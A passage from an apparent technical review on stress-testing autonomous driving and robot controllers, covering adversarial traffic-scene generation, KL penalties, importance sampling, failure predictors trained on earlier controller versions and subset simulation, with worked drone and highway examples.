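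For comparison, the team ran the Intelligent Driver Model under the same random errors, and it crashed in 40.1% of runs. Traffic researchers use this formula to represent ordinary drivers, who crash in far fewer cut-ins, so the errors must be much harder to cope with than those in everyday driving. This is expected, because the noise model serves as an upper limit. The formula is also unusually vulnerable to such errors because it sets the car's acceleration from the latest reading alone. Its collisions were mild, at relative speeds of around 1 metre per second, compared with 11 to 13 for the collisions that the two searches found.

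The baseline makes the planner's record more impressive, because the planner completed 2,000 runs without failing under errors that made the formula fail in hundreds. Testing the formula in these conditions would not require a special search, since random testing finds a failure every two or three runs.

### Grouping failures by their common pattern

Developers can only make use of hundreds of failures if they can sort them. Each truck failure is a long list of position errors, with one pair for each moment. Principal component analysis finds patterns that account for most of the differences between these lists. It then describes each list as the average list plus some amount of each pattern.

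When Delecki and colleagues applied the analysis to the lunar lander's failures, the first pattern was a constant error in the measured position and tilt, which makes the lander drift. The failures fell into two groups because some contained a positive amount of this pattern and others a negative amount. The analysis reduced a list of 400 numbers to a diagnosis that an engineer can act on: a steady sensor offset in either direction makes the lander miss the pad.

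Warner and colleagues analysed 300 stress-testing failures in this way. A clustering program sorted them into three groups. The team then converted the centre of each group back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". These sequences caused collisions in every scenario the team tried, so they work as compact test cases. The largest values in the patterns came just before the collision, so developers can see which moments matter most.

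The typical sequences also exposed a flaw in the search. A collision required an error to the left, but the agent first added errors to the right, which made the sequence less probable without helping to cause a collision.

The first three patterns explained only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road, so the groups leave out a lot of detail. Variation also doesn't show how much an error matters, since an error that all the collisions require could be the same in every failure and so not vary at all. The team nevertheless concludes that errors along the road matter more than sideways errors because they varied more from failure to failure, even though the necessary error to the left was a sideways one.

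### Steering whole traffic scenes towards danger

A car faces danger from other drivers as well as from sensor errors. To test how it copes with those drivers, a tester needs vehicles that behave dangerously but still drive like people. Rahmani and colleagues call balancing these two demands the central challenge in generating safety-critical scenes.

One approach uses a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic to generate the paths of all the vehicles in a scene. A second program scores how dangerous a path is for the car under test. At each generation step, this program calculates which small change to the path would increase the danger and shifts the path in that direction. The traffic model stays the same, so a tester can switch from cut-ins to sudden braking by changing how danger is scored.

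Pal, Kumar and colleagues (*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, 2026) used this method on 25 scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving. In each scene they steered one vehicle to cut in and brake. They found that aiming at the tested car's current position tends to cause abrupt collisions that leave it little chance to react, so at intersections their method aims at where the car will be a moment later.

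They tested two learned planners. One was Diffusion Planner, which Zeng and colleagues also tested, and the other was their own modified version of it:

| Planner | Score in normal traffic | Score with the adversary | At-fault collisions in normal traffic | At-fault collisions with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 80 | 67 | 4% | 23% |
| Modified version | 85 | 54 | 4% | 26% |

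The planner that did better in normal traffic did worse in the stress tests. Their collision rates are too close to separate the two, since one scene out of 25 is worth four percentage points, but the difference in their scores is larger. The authors picked the scenes by hand and acknowledge that this may have introduced a bias. The planners also shared a weakness in the cut-in and braking scenes, where both only braked and never tried to steer around the danger.

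### The KL penalty

Without a restraint, the steering would produce vehicles that swerve into the car at any cost. Many generators therefore include a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the distribution q(x) of generated scenes and the nominal distribution p(x):

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ) dx

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q puts more probability on outcomes that are rare under p. If the drone's tester used only strong gusts, which occur with frequency 0.0099, the divergence would be ln(1/0.0099) = 4.6. If it used only extreme gusts, which occur with frequency 0.0001, the divergence would be 9.2.

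The generator then maximises the average danger minus λ times the divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the chance of failure f(x) measures the danger, the best distribution has a simple form:

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(f(x)/λ)

For the gusts, this gives:

| Penalty strength λ | Share of extreme gusts | Landings that fail | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0 |
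| 0.2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 69% | 5.7 |

Lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.1 changes the sampled weather from nearly normal to mostly extreme gusts. No value of λ is inherently correct, so the tester has to choose one and check the resulting samples.

The penalty also discourages mode collapse. Subtracting the divergence adds the average of ln p(x), which favours probable environments, and the average of −ln q(x), which is larger when q is more spread out. Adaptive stress testing rewards only the first, so a search is not penalised for always returning the same failure. When x fully determines the outcome, the KL penalty keeps failures in exactly the same proportions as in the failure distribution. Traffic generators usually lose this property because their graded danger scores favour some failures over others.

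Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, apply the idea to each nudge. If uₜ is the nudge at time t of the generation process and gₜ is the amount of random noise at that time, the divergence from normal traffic is the average over generated scenes of

∫ ½ (uₜ/gₜ)² dt

Doubling the size of a nudge therefore quadruples its penalty. To keep the total penalty low, the program nudges only a few vehicles that are in a position to cause trouble, and lets the others drive normally apart from corrections for physics and traffic rules. In practice, the tester sets the strength of the push towards danger by hand.

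On scenes from nuScenes, this generator caused collisions in 60% of runs, compared with 51% for the next-best of five others. Its realism score, which measures how closely speeds and other motion statistics match recorded ones, was 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for the generator that reached 51%. A generator that stayed closer to normal traffic scored 0.80 for realism but caused collisions in only 1% of runs.

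*Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same KL penalty when training simulated drivers to avoid collisions. It finds that weakening the penalty reduces collisions further but risks making the driving less human-like.

### What realism costs

*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes the conflict between danger and realism as a recurring one, and several studies have measured it. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, built a generator with an adjustable danger setting. They train one version of a traffic model to favour collisions and another to favour realism, then blend the numerical weights of the two networks to get anything in between. They tested three settings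 against a car that repeats its recorded path whatever happens, and against a driver trained by reinforcement learning:

| Danger setting | Collisions, recorded path | Collisions, trained driver | Penalty for unrealistic behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 11% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 76% | 28% | 1.43 |

The first half of the range adds 34 percentage points to the collision rate against the recorded path, for a small loss of realism, but only about 2 points against a trained driver that can react. Most of the extra collisions with the recorded path depend on a car that makes no attempt to avoid them. The generator had to use the second half of the range, where the realism penalty triples, to challenge the trained driver.

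Some requirements reduce the collision rate much less than others. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a generator that rejects any scene that breaks traffic rules or physical limits. With neither restriction, it caused collisions with the recorded path in 96.2% of scenes, but 58.8% of scenes contained excessive acceleration. With both, excessive acceleration fell to 13% of scenes, while collisions fell only to 92.4%. Enforcing the traffic rules alone raised excessive acceleration to 89.8%, because the generator replaced the prohibited manoeuvres with harsher ones. A tester who restricts one kind of unrealistic behaviour should therefore check whether another has increased.

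The realism scores can miss large changes. When Guo and colleagues removed the part of their method that enforces physical and traffic rules, the collision rate rose from 51% to 88% and the average impact speed rose from 2 to 17 metres per second, but the realism score fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. A score based on overall motion statistics probably gives little weight to a few seconds of violent motion.

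Collision rates from different studies are not comparable either. *CCFM* (2026) and Guo and colleagues both tested two older generators, STRIVE and CCDiff, on nuScenes. STRIVE caused collisions in 21% of runs in *CCFM* and 51% in Guo and colleagues' study, while CCDiff caused them in 4% and 40%. The studies used different test setups, which affected the results more than the choice of generator did in many of the comparisons within each study.

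## Estimating the failure rate from deliberately hard tests

To estimate the failure rate P from deliberately hard tests, a tester has to know how often each environment occurs in use and how likely the tester was to pick it. Importance sampling is the standard method for combining these two probabilities.

### Weighting each failure

The tester replaces the nominal distribution p(x) with a proposal distribution q(x) that makes hard environments more common. After drawing n environments from q and running the controller once in each, the tester gives every run an importance weight:

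w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

If strong gusts are 50 times as common in the tests as in real weather, a crash in one of them counts as a fiftieth of a crash. The estimate of the failure rate is the average of the weighted results,

P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. This is correct on average because q cancels out:

∫ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) dx = ∫ p(x)f(x) dx = P

The cancellation works only where q(x) is above zero, so the proposal must give some probability to every environment that occurs in use and in which the controller can fail. It can leave out environments in which the controller never fails, such as calm air for the landing drone.

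Suppose a tester breaks this condition by flying the drone only in extreme gusts, which make up 0.0001 of real weather. Every landing ends in a crash and every crash has a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is exactly 0.0001. The true rate is 0.000685, almost seven times as high. More landings would not change the estimate.

### The square-root rule

Many proposals give the right answer on average, but some need far fewer runs than others. The variance of the estimate is

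Var(P̂) = (1/n) [ ∫ p(x)²f(x)/q(x) dx − P² ]

Since P is fixed, the best proposal is the one that makes the integral smallest. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, sets a lower limit:

( ∫ p(x)√f(x) dx )² ≤ ∫ p(x)²f(x)/q(x) dx × ∫ q(x) dx

The last integral is 1, because q is a probability distribution. The two sides are equal when q is proportional to p√f, so the best proposal is

q*(x) ∝ p(x)√f(x)

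Uesato and colleagues prove this rule for runs that either pass or fail. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) had already solved the case of graded outcomes, which Uesato and colleagues describe as an open question. In that case, the root mean square of the outcome in environment x replaces √f(x). A tester could use this version to estimate, for example, the average cost of repairs per landing.

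Taking the square root of f moves more of the tests to environments where failures are unlikely but possible. The failure distribution, which is proportional to pf, puts too few tests there when chance also affects the outcome. Failures in those environments are then infrequent and have large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. When x fully determines the outcome, f is 0 or 1 and the two proposals are the same. Every run then fails with a weight of exactly P, so a single run would be enough, although the tester would have to know P already to calculate the weight.

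For the drone's four kinds of gust, the proposals compare as follows:

| | Random testing | Failure distribution | Best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in calm air | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Tests in moderate gusts | 9% | 13% | 55% |
| Tests in strong gusts | 0.99% | 72% | 43% |
| Tests in extreme gusts | 0.01% | 15% | 2% |
| Reduction in variance | – | 10-fold | 26-fold |
| Landings for a 10% relative standard error | 146,000 | 14,500 | 5,600 |

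The best proposal puts more than half of the tests in moderate gusts, where the drone crashes only once in a thousand landings. On average, 1,000 tests would produce about 21 crashes in strong gusts, 19 in extreme gusts and only 0.55 in moderate gusts. Each crash has a weight of 0.023 in strong gusts, 0.005 in extreme gusts and 0.163 in moderate gusts, so one crash in moderate gusts counts as much as about seven in strong gusts or 32 in extreme gusts. There is a 58% chance that 1,000 tests include no crashes in moderate gusts, and the estimate will then usually be somewhat too low.

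Even the best proposal leaves some variance, because whether the drone survives a given gust is still partly random. Chen and Choe give a formula for this remaining variance. For the drone, no choice of gusts can improve on the 26-fold reduction while the weighted average stays the same.

### Finding a good proposal

The best proposal depends on f(x), which the tester does not know, so Chen and Choe divide the runs into two stages. In the first, the tester runs the controller in environments drawn from a rough initial proposal and uses the results to estimate f. In the second, the tester draws the remaining environments from the proposal that would be best if that estimate were correct. If the tester knows the general form of f and only has to fit its parameters, the first stage should grow in proportion to n^(2/3), so a budget 1,000 times as large calls for a first stage only 100 times as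 large.

The method was applied to a wind turbine simulator that takes about a minute to simulate ten minutes of operation. Engineers want to know the chance of a failure in 50 years, but simulating 50 years just once would take five years on a single computer. Adaptive importance sampling also updates the proposal distribution repeatedly. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used it to estimate the accident probability of OpenPilot, a commercial driving system from Comma AI.

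These methods have trouble with very reliable controllers when each run yields only a pass or a failure. With Uesato and colleagues' humanoid, for example, a first stage of 10,000 episodes would probably include no falls, so the tester would have nothing to fit.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Uesato and colleagues used failures from the controller's own training. A controller that learns by trial and error fails often at first, and developers can record where it fails. The team trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the environment, how far that version of the controller had been trained, and how much random noise the training program was adding to its actions. They left out the earliest part of training, when the controllers failed very often. Most later work on failure predictors for learned controllers builds on this study.

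The environment was the shape of the track in a simulated driving task, and the starting posture in the humanoid task. To find a failure, the program drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 postures from the nominal distribution, ran the controller in the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the controller failed. The table gives the median over five controllers for each task:

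| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100-fold |

The saving in time was smaller, because training the predictor also takes time. For the humanoid, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a fall. Training the predictor took 70 minutes, and testing with it then found a fall in about six minutes, so the whole process was 61 times as fast.

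A simpler method is to run the finished controller in every environment where an earlier version failed. For the median humanoid, this took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure. For one of the five humanoids, it never found any, because that controller had learned to handle all the recorded cases but still had other weaknesses. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur under the nominal distribution, and the controllers passed all of them.

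### From finding failures to estimating their rate

To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to build a proposal. A program draws environments from p(x) and accepts each with probability √f(x), using the predicted f, so the accepted environments follow the square-root rule. With a perfect predictor, the program would accept no calm air, 3% of moderate gusts, 22% of strong gusts and all extreme ones. It would need about 194 draws for each test, but a draw takes only one calculation by the predictor, while a test needs a full simulation. The weight of each test is the average of √f over the nominal distribution, divided by √f for that environment.

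The estimate is correct on average even when the predictor is inaccurate, as long as no prediction is zero where the controller can fail. If every prediction is half the true chance of failure, the proposal is the same as with accurate predictions, because only the relative sizes matter. If the relative sizes are wrong, the estimate needs more runs.

The team counted how many episodes each method needed to estimate the rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence:

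| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes | 34-fold |

A factor of three is a wide margin. If the true rate is 1 in 110,000, any estimate between about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 37,000 falls within it. The improvements are also much smaller than for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to account for every kind of failure. A predictor that recognises only one kind can find a failure quickly but will estimate the rate badly.

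Uesato and colleagues take the results as evidence that their predictor covers all the important kinds of failure, since missing one would have made the estimates vary wildly. They could check this because their simulators were fast enough to run 5 million random episodes of driving and 20 million of the humanoid. Someone testing a slower system could not do the same check.

They also used the method to choose among their 50 versions of the humanoid controller. After about 500,000 random episodes in total, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so random testing could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they quickly found the weak versions and chose one that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

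### Do earlier versions fail in the same way?

The method assumes that earlier versions of a controller fail in ways related to the failures of the finished one. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a chance of failure that splits into two factors, one for the difficulty of the environment and one for the weakness of the controller:

f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ)

Here θ describes the version of the controller. If the formula holds, the predictor can learn g(x) from weak versions that fail often, and an error in h(θ) does no harm because it changes every prediction by the same factor. The team acknowledges that the method is not enough if the finished controller fails in entirely new ways. For example, early versions of the drone's controller might crash so often in gusts that the records contain no information about heavy parcels. If the finished version handles gusts well but drops too fast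 with a heavy parcel, the predictor will direct the tests to the wrong conditions.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, independently tested the predictor on a car that had learned to brake for an obstacle. When a patch of the road had different friction, random testing needed an average of 22,252 episodes to find a failure, and the predictor needed 36. However, the predictor's performance varied greatly with how training had gone. The controllers did not improve steadily, so failures from one stage of training were sometimes a poor guide to the next. They also fitted a probability distribution directly to the recorded failures and drew tests from it. Over ten searches, this method found a failure in an average of six episodes, compared with 24 for the predictor.

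Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, provide a more direct check. They took training records for three simulated tasks and ran the finished controllers again in most of the recorded environments. The percentages in the last three columns are approximate, since they come from rounded failure rates:

| Task | Finished controller's failure rate | Recorded failures that it now passed | Its failures that an earlier version had passed |
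|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 1.4% | 60% | 30% |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 6.6% | 59% | 57% |
| Driving by camera | 12.8% | 38% | 44% |

The finished controllers therefore passed many of the tests that earlier versions had failed, and failed some that earlier versions had passed. Some of these changes are due to chance. Even so, the finished controllers were more likely to fail in an environment where an earlier version had failed than in an average one: about five times as likely in the driving task, six times in the humanoid task, and nearly 30 times in the parking task. These results partly support the assumption, but only for controllers that fail fairly often. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested was several thousand times as reliable as the one in this study.

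### What later studies did with the predictor

Later work has mostly used the predictor to find more failures, not to estimate how often they happen. Indago, the program in Biagiola and Tonella's *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), searches for failures by repeatedly altering an environment in whatever way most increases the predicted chance of failure. It runs the controller only in the most promising results. Indago found 50% more failures than drawing many environments and running the controller in the one with the highest prediction. A follow-up, *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), also makes the search favor environments that differ from one another.

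Xu and colleagues found a problem with such counts. Indago's searches start from recorded failures and can simply return them. In one of their own searches on the driving task, 33 of every 37 failures were exact copies of recorded ones. They repeated the comparison with a single predictor of the kind Indago uses, 50 tests per method, and copies excluded:

| Task | Drawing and ranking | Searching from recorded failures |
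|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 2.0 new failures | 4.8 new failures |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| Driving by camera | 4.2 | 5.7 |

Searching still did better in two of the three tasks, but not in the humanoid one.

*DreamTest* replaces the simple predictor with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict each next step of an episode, including the controller's actions. For each candidate environment, the program generates several imagined episodes and scores how likely they are to end in failure. With ten such models combined, the best searches found 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures in 50 tests for the three tasks. Imagining the whole episode made a large difference in the driving task but almost none in the humanoid task, probably because the starting posture largely decides whether the humanoid falls. This may help explain why Uesato and colleagues did so well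 with a predictor that received only the starting posture.

None of these counts gives a failure rate. A program that keeps altering an environment until the score is high does not draw from a known distribution q(x), so the tester cannot calculate the weights. Xu and colleagues also warn that their scores are not true probabilities, because they showed the model extra failures during training. A tester could still use such scores to estimate a rate, because any positive score can define a proposal, provided that the tester records the probability of drawing each environment.

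### Limiting the damage from a bad proposal

If a proposal produces some failures much less often than they occur in use, the few that appear will have enormous weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce harmful outputs, calls this under-coverage and notes that it can ruin an estimate even when the proposal produces many failures.

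A common protection is to draw some of the tests from the nominal distribution. The tester uses a mixture,

q(x) = αs(x) + (1 − α)p(x)

where s(x) is the distribution that the tester believes to be best, and α is the share of tests drawn from it. Since q(x) is never less than (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the largest possible weight is 2.

For the drone, mixing the best proposal equally with ordinary weather reduces the variance 14-fold instead of 26-fold, but it limits the harm from a bad choice of s. If s contains only extreme gusts, the mixture still gives the right answer on average, and its variance is 1.7 times that of random testing. Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar precaution, running random testing alongside the predictor and using the random result if it includes several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of runs.

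A cap on the weights also makes it possible to calculate a guaranteed upper limit for the failure rate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, show that, with probability at least 1 − β,

P ≤ P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(n − 1)(1 − α)]

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. A proposal that concentrates on the right environments makes V small and brings the limit closer to the estimate. The last term is the price of allowing for large weights that the tester has not yet seen.

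They tested the formula on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, with β set to one in a million, the upper limit on the failure rate was 0.0138. Random testing gave an equivalent limit of 0.0143, and the failure rate in 100 million random runs was 0.0137. The improvement was modest partly because some failures fell outside the region where they expected them. Failures were also fairly common, so random testing already worked well.

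### Weighted tests of real and simulated robots

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used weighted tests to measure the failure rates of learned robot controllers. They trained a small network to score each environment's risk, drew risky environments more often, and mixed in some uniform draws so that every environment could still be drawn.

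In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot walked over bumps and hollows. Its original controller had an estimated failure rate of 0.000358, so 120,000 random runs would have produced about 43 failures. On harder terrain chosen using the score, the controller failed at least 681 times in about the same number of runs.

The team also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate, using only 50 trials per controller. The estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original controller (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% after further training on risky cases (95% interval 1.3% to 6.6%).

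Testers often judge a weighted sample by its effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of trials when all the weights are the same and falls as they become more uneven. This measure is misleading for the robot arm because it includes the weights of successful trials, which add nothing to the estimated failure rate. The arm's 50 trials had an effective sample size of 12.44, equivalent to about 12 random trials, but the interval that He and colleagues report is narrower than even 50 random trials would give. At a failure rate of 11%, 50 random trials would have a margin of about nine percentage points either way. However, the team calculated its intervals by resampling the same 50 trials, so the intervals cannot allow for a heavily weighted failure that did not happen to occur.

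Long runs make the weights harder to control. If the tester chooses a disturbance at every step, the run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If the tester doubles the probability of the gust that blows in each of 20 seconds, the run's weight is (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* therefore lets the proposal depend on the state of the system at each step. The tester can then leave the disturbances close to normal when changing them would make little difference.

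### Subset simulation

Subset simulation estimates a very small probability by splitting it into several larger ones, and it needs no importance weights. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to estimate how likely buildings and bridges are to fail in earthquakes. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to an older technique called multilevel splitting.

Suppose the drone misses the pad once in a million landings. Few of those landings come close to missing, but one in ten might end within 40 centimetres of the edge. Of those, one in ten might end within 25 centimetres, and so on through smaller and smaller distances until the drone misses. Every miss belongs to all of the earlier groups, so the probabilities multiply. With six levels of 0.1 each, the result is

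P = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains how a tester finds the levels:

1. Draw 1,000 environments from the nominal distribution, run the controller in each, and score how close it came to failing.
2. Keep the 100 environments with the worst scores, and set the threshold just below them.
3. Make small random changes to these environments, favouring changes that the nominal distribution makes more probable. Run the controller in each new environment, and keep it if its score is still beyond the threshold. Otherwise, count the old environment again.
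4. Continue until there are 1,000 environments beyond the threshold, then return to step 2.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the environments at a level are failures. Multiply the share that failed by 0.1 for each earlier level.

For a failure rate of one in a million, this takes about 5,500 runs, with 1,000 at the start and 900 new ones at each of the next five levels. If the environments at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be about 23%, and random testing would need more than 18 million runs to match it. In practice, this method's error is larger because step 3 produces environments that resemble one another.

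The method needs a graded score. If each run only passes or fails, the first 1,000 landings will almost certainly all pass, and the tester cannot tell which 100 to keep. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not comparing their predictor with subset simulation. They could have scored their humanoid task by the head's lowest height in each run, since they defined a fall as the head dropping below 0.7 metres. It is unclear whether this would have helped, because a humanoid that balances well until it suddenly topples would give little warning in the earlier levels.

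The score also has to lead the search towards all the important failures. Suppose the drone usually misses the pad because of gusts, but occasionally crashes from the centre of the pad when its position sensor freezes. Landings that almost trigger the sensor fault look safe, so the program would discard them at the first level. Scoring environments by their harshness would not solve this, because a controller that passes a hard test may fail an easier one, as Li and colleagues found with driving systems. Zuev's version also assumes that the same environment always gives the same score, so the tester has to include every source of randomness in x.

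Multilevel splitting can handle randomness during a run by copying the runs that have come closest to failure and continuing each copy with new random events. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies it to a simulated car that changes lanes to avoid an obstacle while its sensors make random errors. As each run unfolds, a program scores how close it is to breaking a safety requirement.

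In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 studies of driving tests to 21 practitioners at one large automotive company. One study used subset simulation to estimate how often a driving system fails when following other cars. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that the large number of variables in a traffic scenario was a key limitation.

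The number of variables is not an obstacle in itself. Zuev notes that structural engineering problems often have about a thousand. Engineers can usually convert those variables into independent random numbers with a known distribution. This is much harder for traffic, because each driver reacts to the others. Commenting on another study, the practitioners said that a statistical model of traffic has to capture complicated relationships between variables. Subset simulation and importance sampling both depend on such a model.

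## Traffic simulations that turn adversarial only at critical moments

Importance sampling works well for short scenes, such as one car cutting in over a few seconds. But on a real trip, dozens of vehicles each make a new choice every second. A run's weight is the product of the weights of all these choices, so changing each choice's probability even slightly makes the weights vary so much between runs that a handful of runs dominate the estimate.

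*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, the Michigan study that modelled highway traffic from driving records, uses a known lower limit for the variance of one weighted run:

σ² ≥ P²(e^D − 1)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal and the one the tester uses. The divergences of the separate choices add up, so D grows in proportion to the number of vehicles times the number of seconds, and the variance grows exponentially.

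Suppose each choice adds a divergence of only 0.01. Twenty vehicles make 1,200 choices in a minute, so D is 12, and reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes at least 16 million runs. A two-minute trip takes at least 2.6 trillion. For a failure rate of one in a million, random testing needs 100 million runs regardless of the number of vehicles, so a nearly perfect proposal can need far more runs than random testing. The same problem occurs outside driving. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the values often became too large for the computer to represent.

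### Changing one vehicle at a time

Random testing avoids this problem because every choice keeps its natural probability and so has a weight of exactly 1. The Michigan team combined the two methods in what it calls the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. Its program changes the behaviour of at most one vehicle at a time, and only when that vehicle's next move could lead to a crash. All other vehicles drive naturally.

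The variance then depends on the divergence of the few altered choices, plus a second term that is small if those choices largely decide whether a crash happens. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries happened in crashes involving only one or two vehicles, which suggests that a few vehicles usually do decide it. The proof also assumes that the altered choices are independent of all the others, which is not quite true in traffic, where one driver's braking affects everyone behind. If the assumption fails, the tester may need more runs, but the estimate is still correct on average.

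To decide which vehicle to change, the program looks at every manoeuvre u that each nearby vehicle could make in the current traffic state s. It calculates the manoeuvre's criticality:

V(u | s) = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u)

The first factor, exposure, is how often real drivers make that manoeuvre in that state. The second, challenge, is the chance that the tested car will crash if the vehicle makes it. Their product is the p(x)f(x) from the failure distribution, applied to one manoeuvre instead of a whole environment. A vehicle's criticality C is the sum of these products over all its manoeuvres. A moment is critical when at least one vehicle's criticality exceeds a threshold, which can be zero, and the program then selects the vehicle with the highest criticality.

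In this invented example, each vehicle has one manoeuvre worth considering:

| Nearby vehicle | Manoeuvre | Exposure | Challenge | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead in the same lane | Brakes at 4 m/s² | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| Ahead in the next lane | Cuts in | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Far behind | Changes lanes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The program selects the vehicle in the next lane. Its driver cuts in only a twentieth as often as the driver ahead brakes, but cutting in is 300 times as likely as braking to cause a crash.

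Because the tested car is a black box, the tester does not know the true challenge, and the program estimates it with a surrogate model of the car. The Michigan team used the Intelligent Driver Model for speed and MOBIL, a standard formula, with some randomness added, for lane changes. For one vehicle following another, they used reinforcement learning to estimate the crash probability for each combination of speed, gap and speed difference. This took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

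For other situations, the program considers what both vehicles might do next. Suppose a vehicle ahead in the left lane can stay there or move right, and the tested car can move left, stay or move right. The tested car ends up directly behind the other vehicle in two of the six combinations, when the vehicle moves right and the car stays, or when the vehicle stays and the car moves left. The program takes the crash probability for each of these two from the car-following results and weights it by how likely the combination is.

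### One critical moment

Once the program has selected a vehicle, it draws that vehicle's next manoeuvre from a mixture:

q(u | s) = εP(u | s) + (1 − ε)V(u | s)/C(s)

With probability ε the vehicle behaves naturally, and otherwise the program picks a manoeuvre with probability proportional to its criticality. Like the ordinary weather in the drone's tests, the natural behaviour protects against errors in the surrogate. It limits the importance weight of any single choice to 1/ε.

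Suppose ε is 0.5 and cutting in, with a natural probability of 0.0001, is the only dangerous manoeuvre. The vehicle cuts in with probability 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 = 0.50005, so that choice has a weight of 0.0001/0.50005, or about 0.0002. Every other manoeuvre is half as likely as in natural traffic and has a weight of 2. The vehicle cuts in about half the time instead of once in 10,000 times, and a crash that follows counts as about one five-thousandth of a crash.

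If vehicles make harmless choices at ten critical moments in a row, the run's weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the tested car then crashes in a way the surrogate did not predict, that crash counts as much as five million crashes caused by a cut-in at the first critical moment. A run of ten harmless choices happens only about once in 1,024 times, so the average is still correct, but the estimate jumps whenever such a crash occurs.

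Crashes that the surrogate does predict also become harder to measure later in the trip. Suppose that cutting in always causes a crash. With each further critical moment, a crash there becomes half as likely and its weight doubles. Variance depends on the square of the weight, so these crashes contribute twice as much to the variance each time. From the fourteenth critical moment on, random testing would measure them more precisely.

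### Two controllers on a simulated highway

The Michigan team kept each test to 400 metres, which limits the number of critical moments. They tested one controller built from the same two formulas as the surrogate, and one neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The vehicles around the first controller made 381 manoeuvres per mile, of which the program altered an average of 6.5 (1.7%). Around the neural network, it altered an average of 5.4 out of 351 (1.5%).

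These few changes greatly affected what the controllers encountered. In 2,000 kilometres of natural traffic, neither controller had an accident, and no vehicle cut in less than 1.5 seconds ahead of them. Accidents and cut-ins this close both happened repeatedly over the same distance in the adversarial environment.

The next table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the accident rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

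| | Formula-based controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between accidents | 513,000 miles | 1.54 million miles |
| Tests in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests in the adversarial environment | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Saving | About 500-fold | About 6,000-fold |

The learned controller crashed in 4.6% of the adversarial tests, almost 300,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, its overall accident rate agreed with the rate in natural traffic, as did its rates for five types of crash, such as the tested car hitting a vehicle from behind or a vehicle changing lanes into its side. Comparing rates by crash type is a stricter check than comparing totals, in which too many crashes of one type could cancel out too few of another.

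The team also varied ε and repeated each experiment ten times. These are the average numbers of tests:

| Share of natural choices ε | Formula-based controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185,000 | 9,400 |
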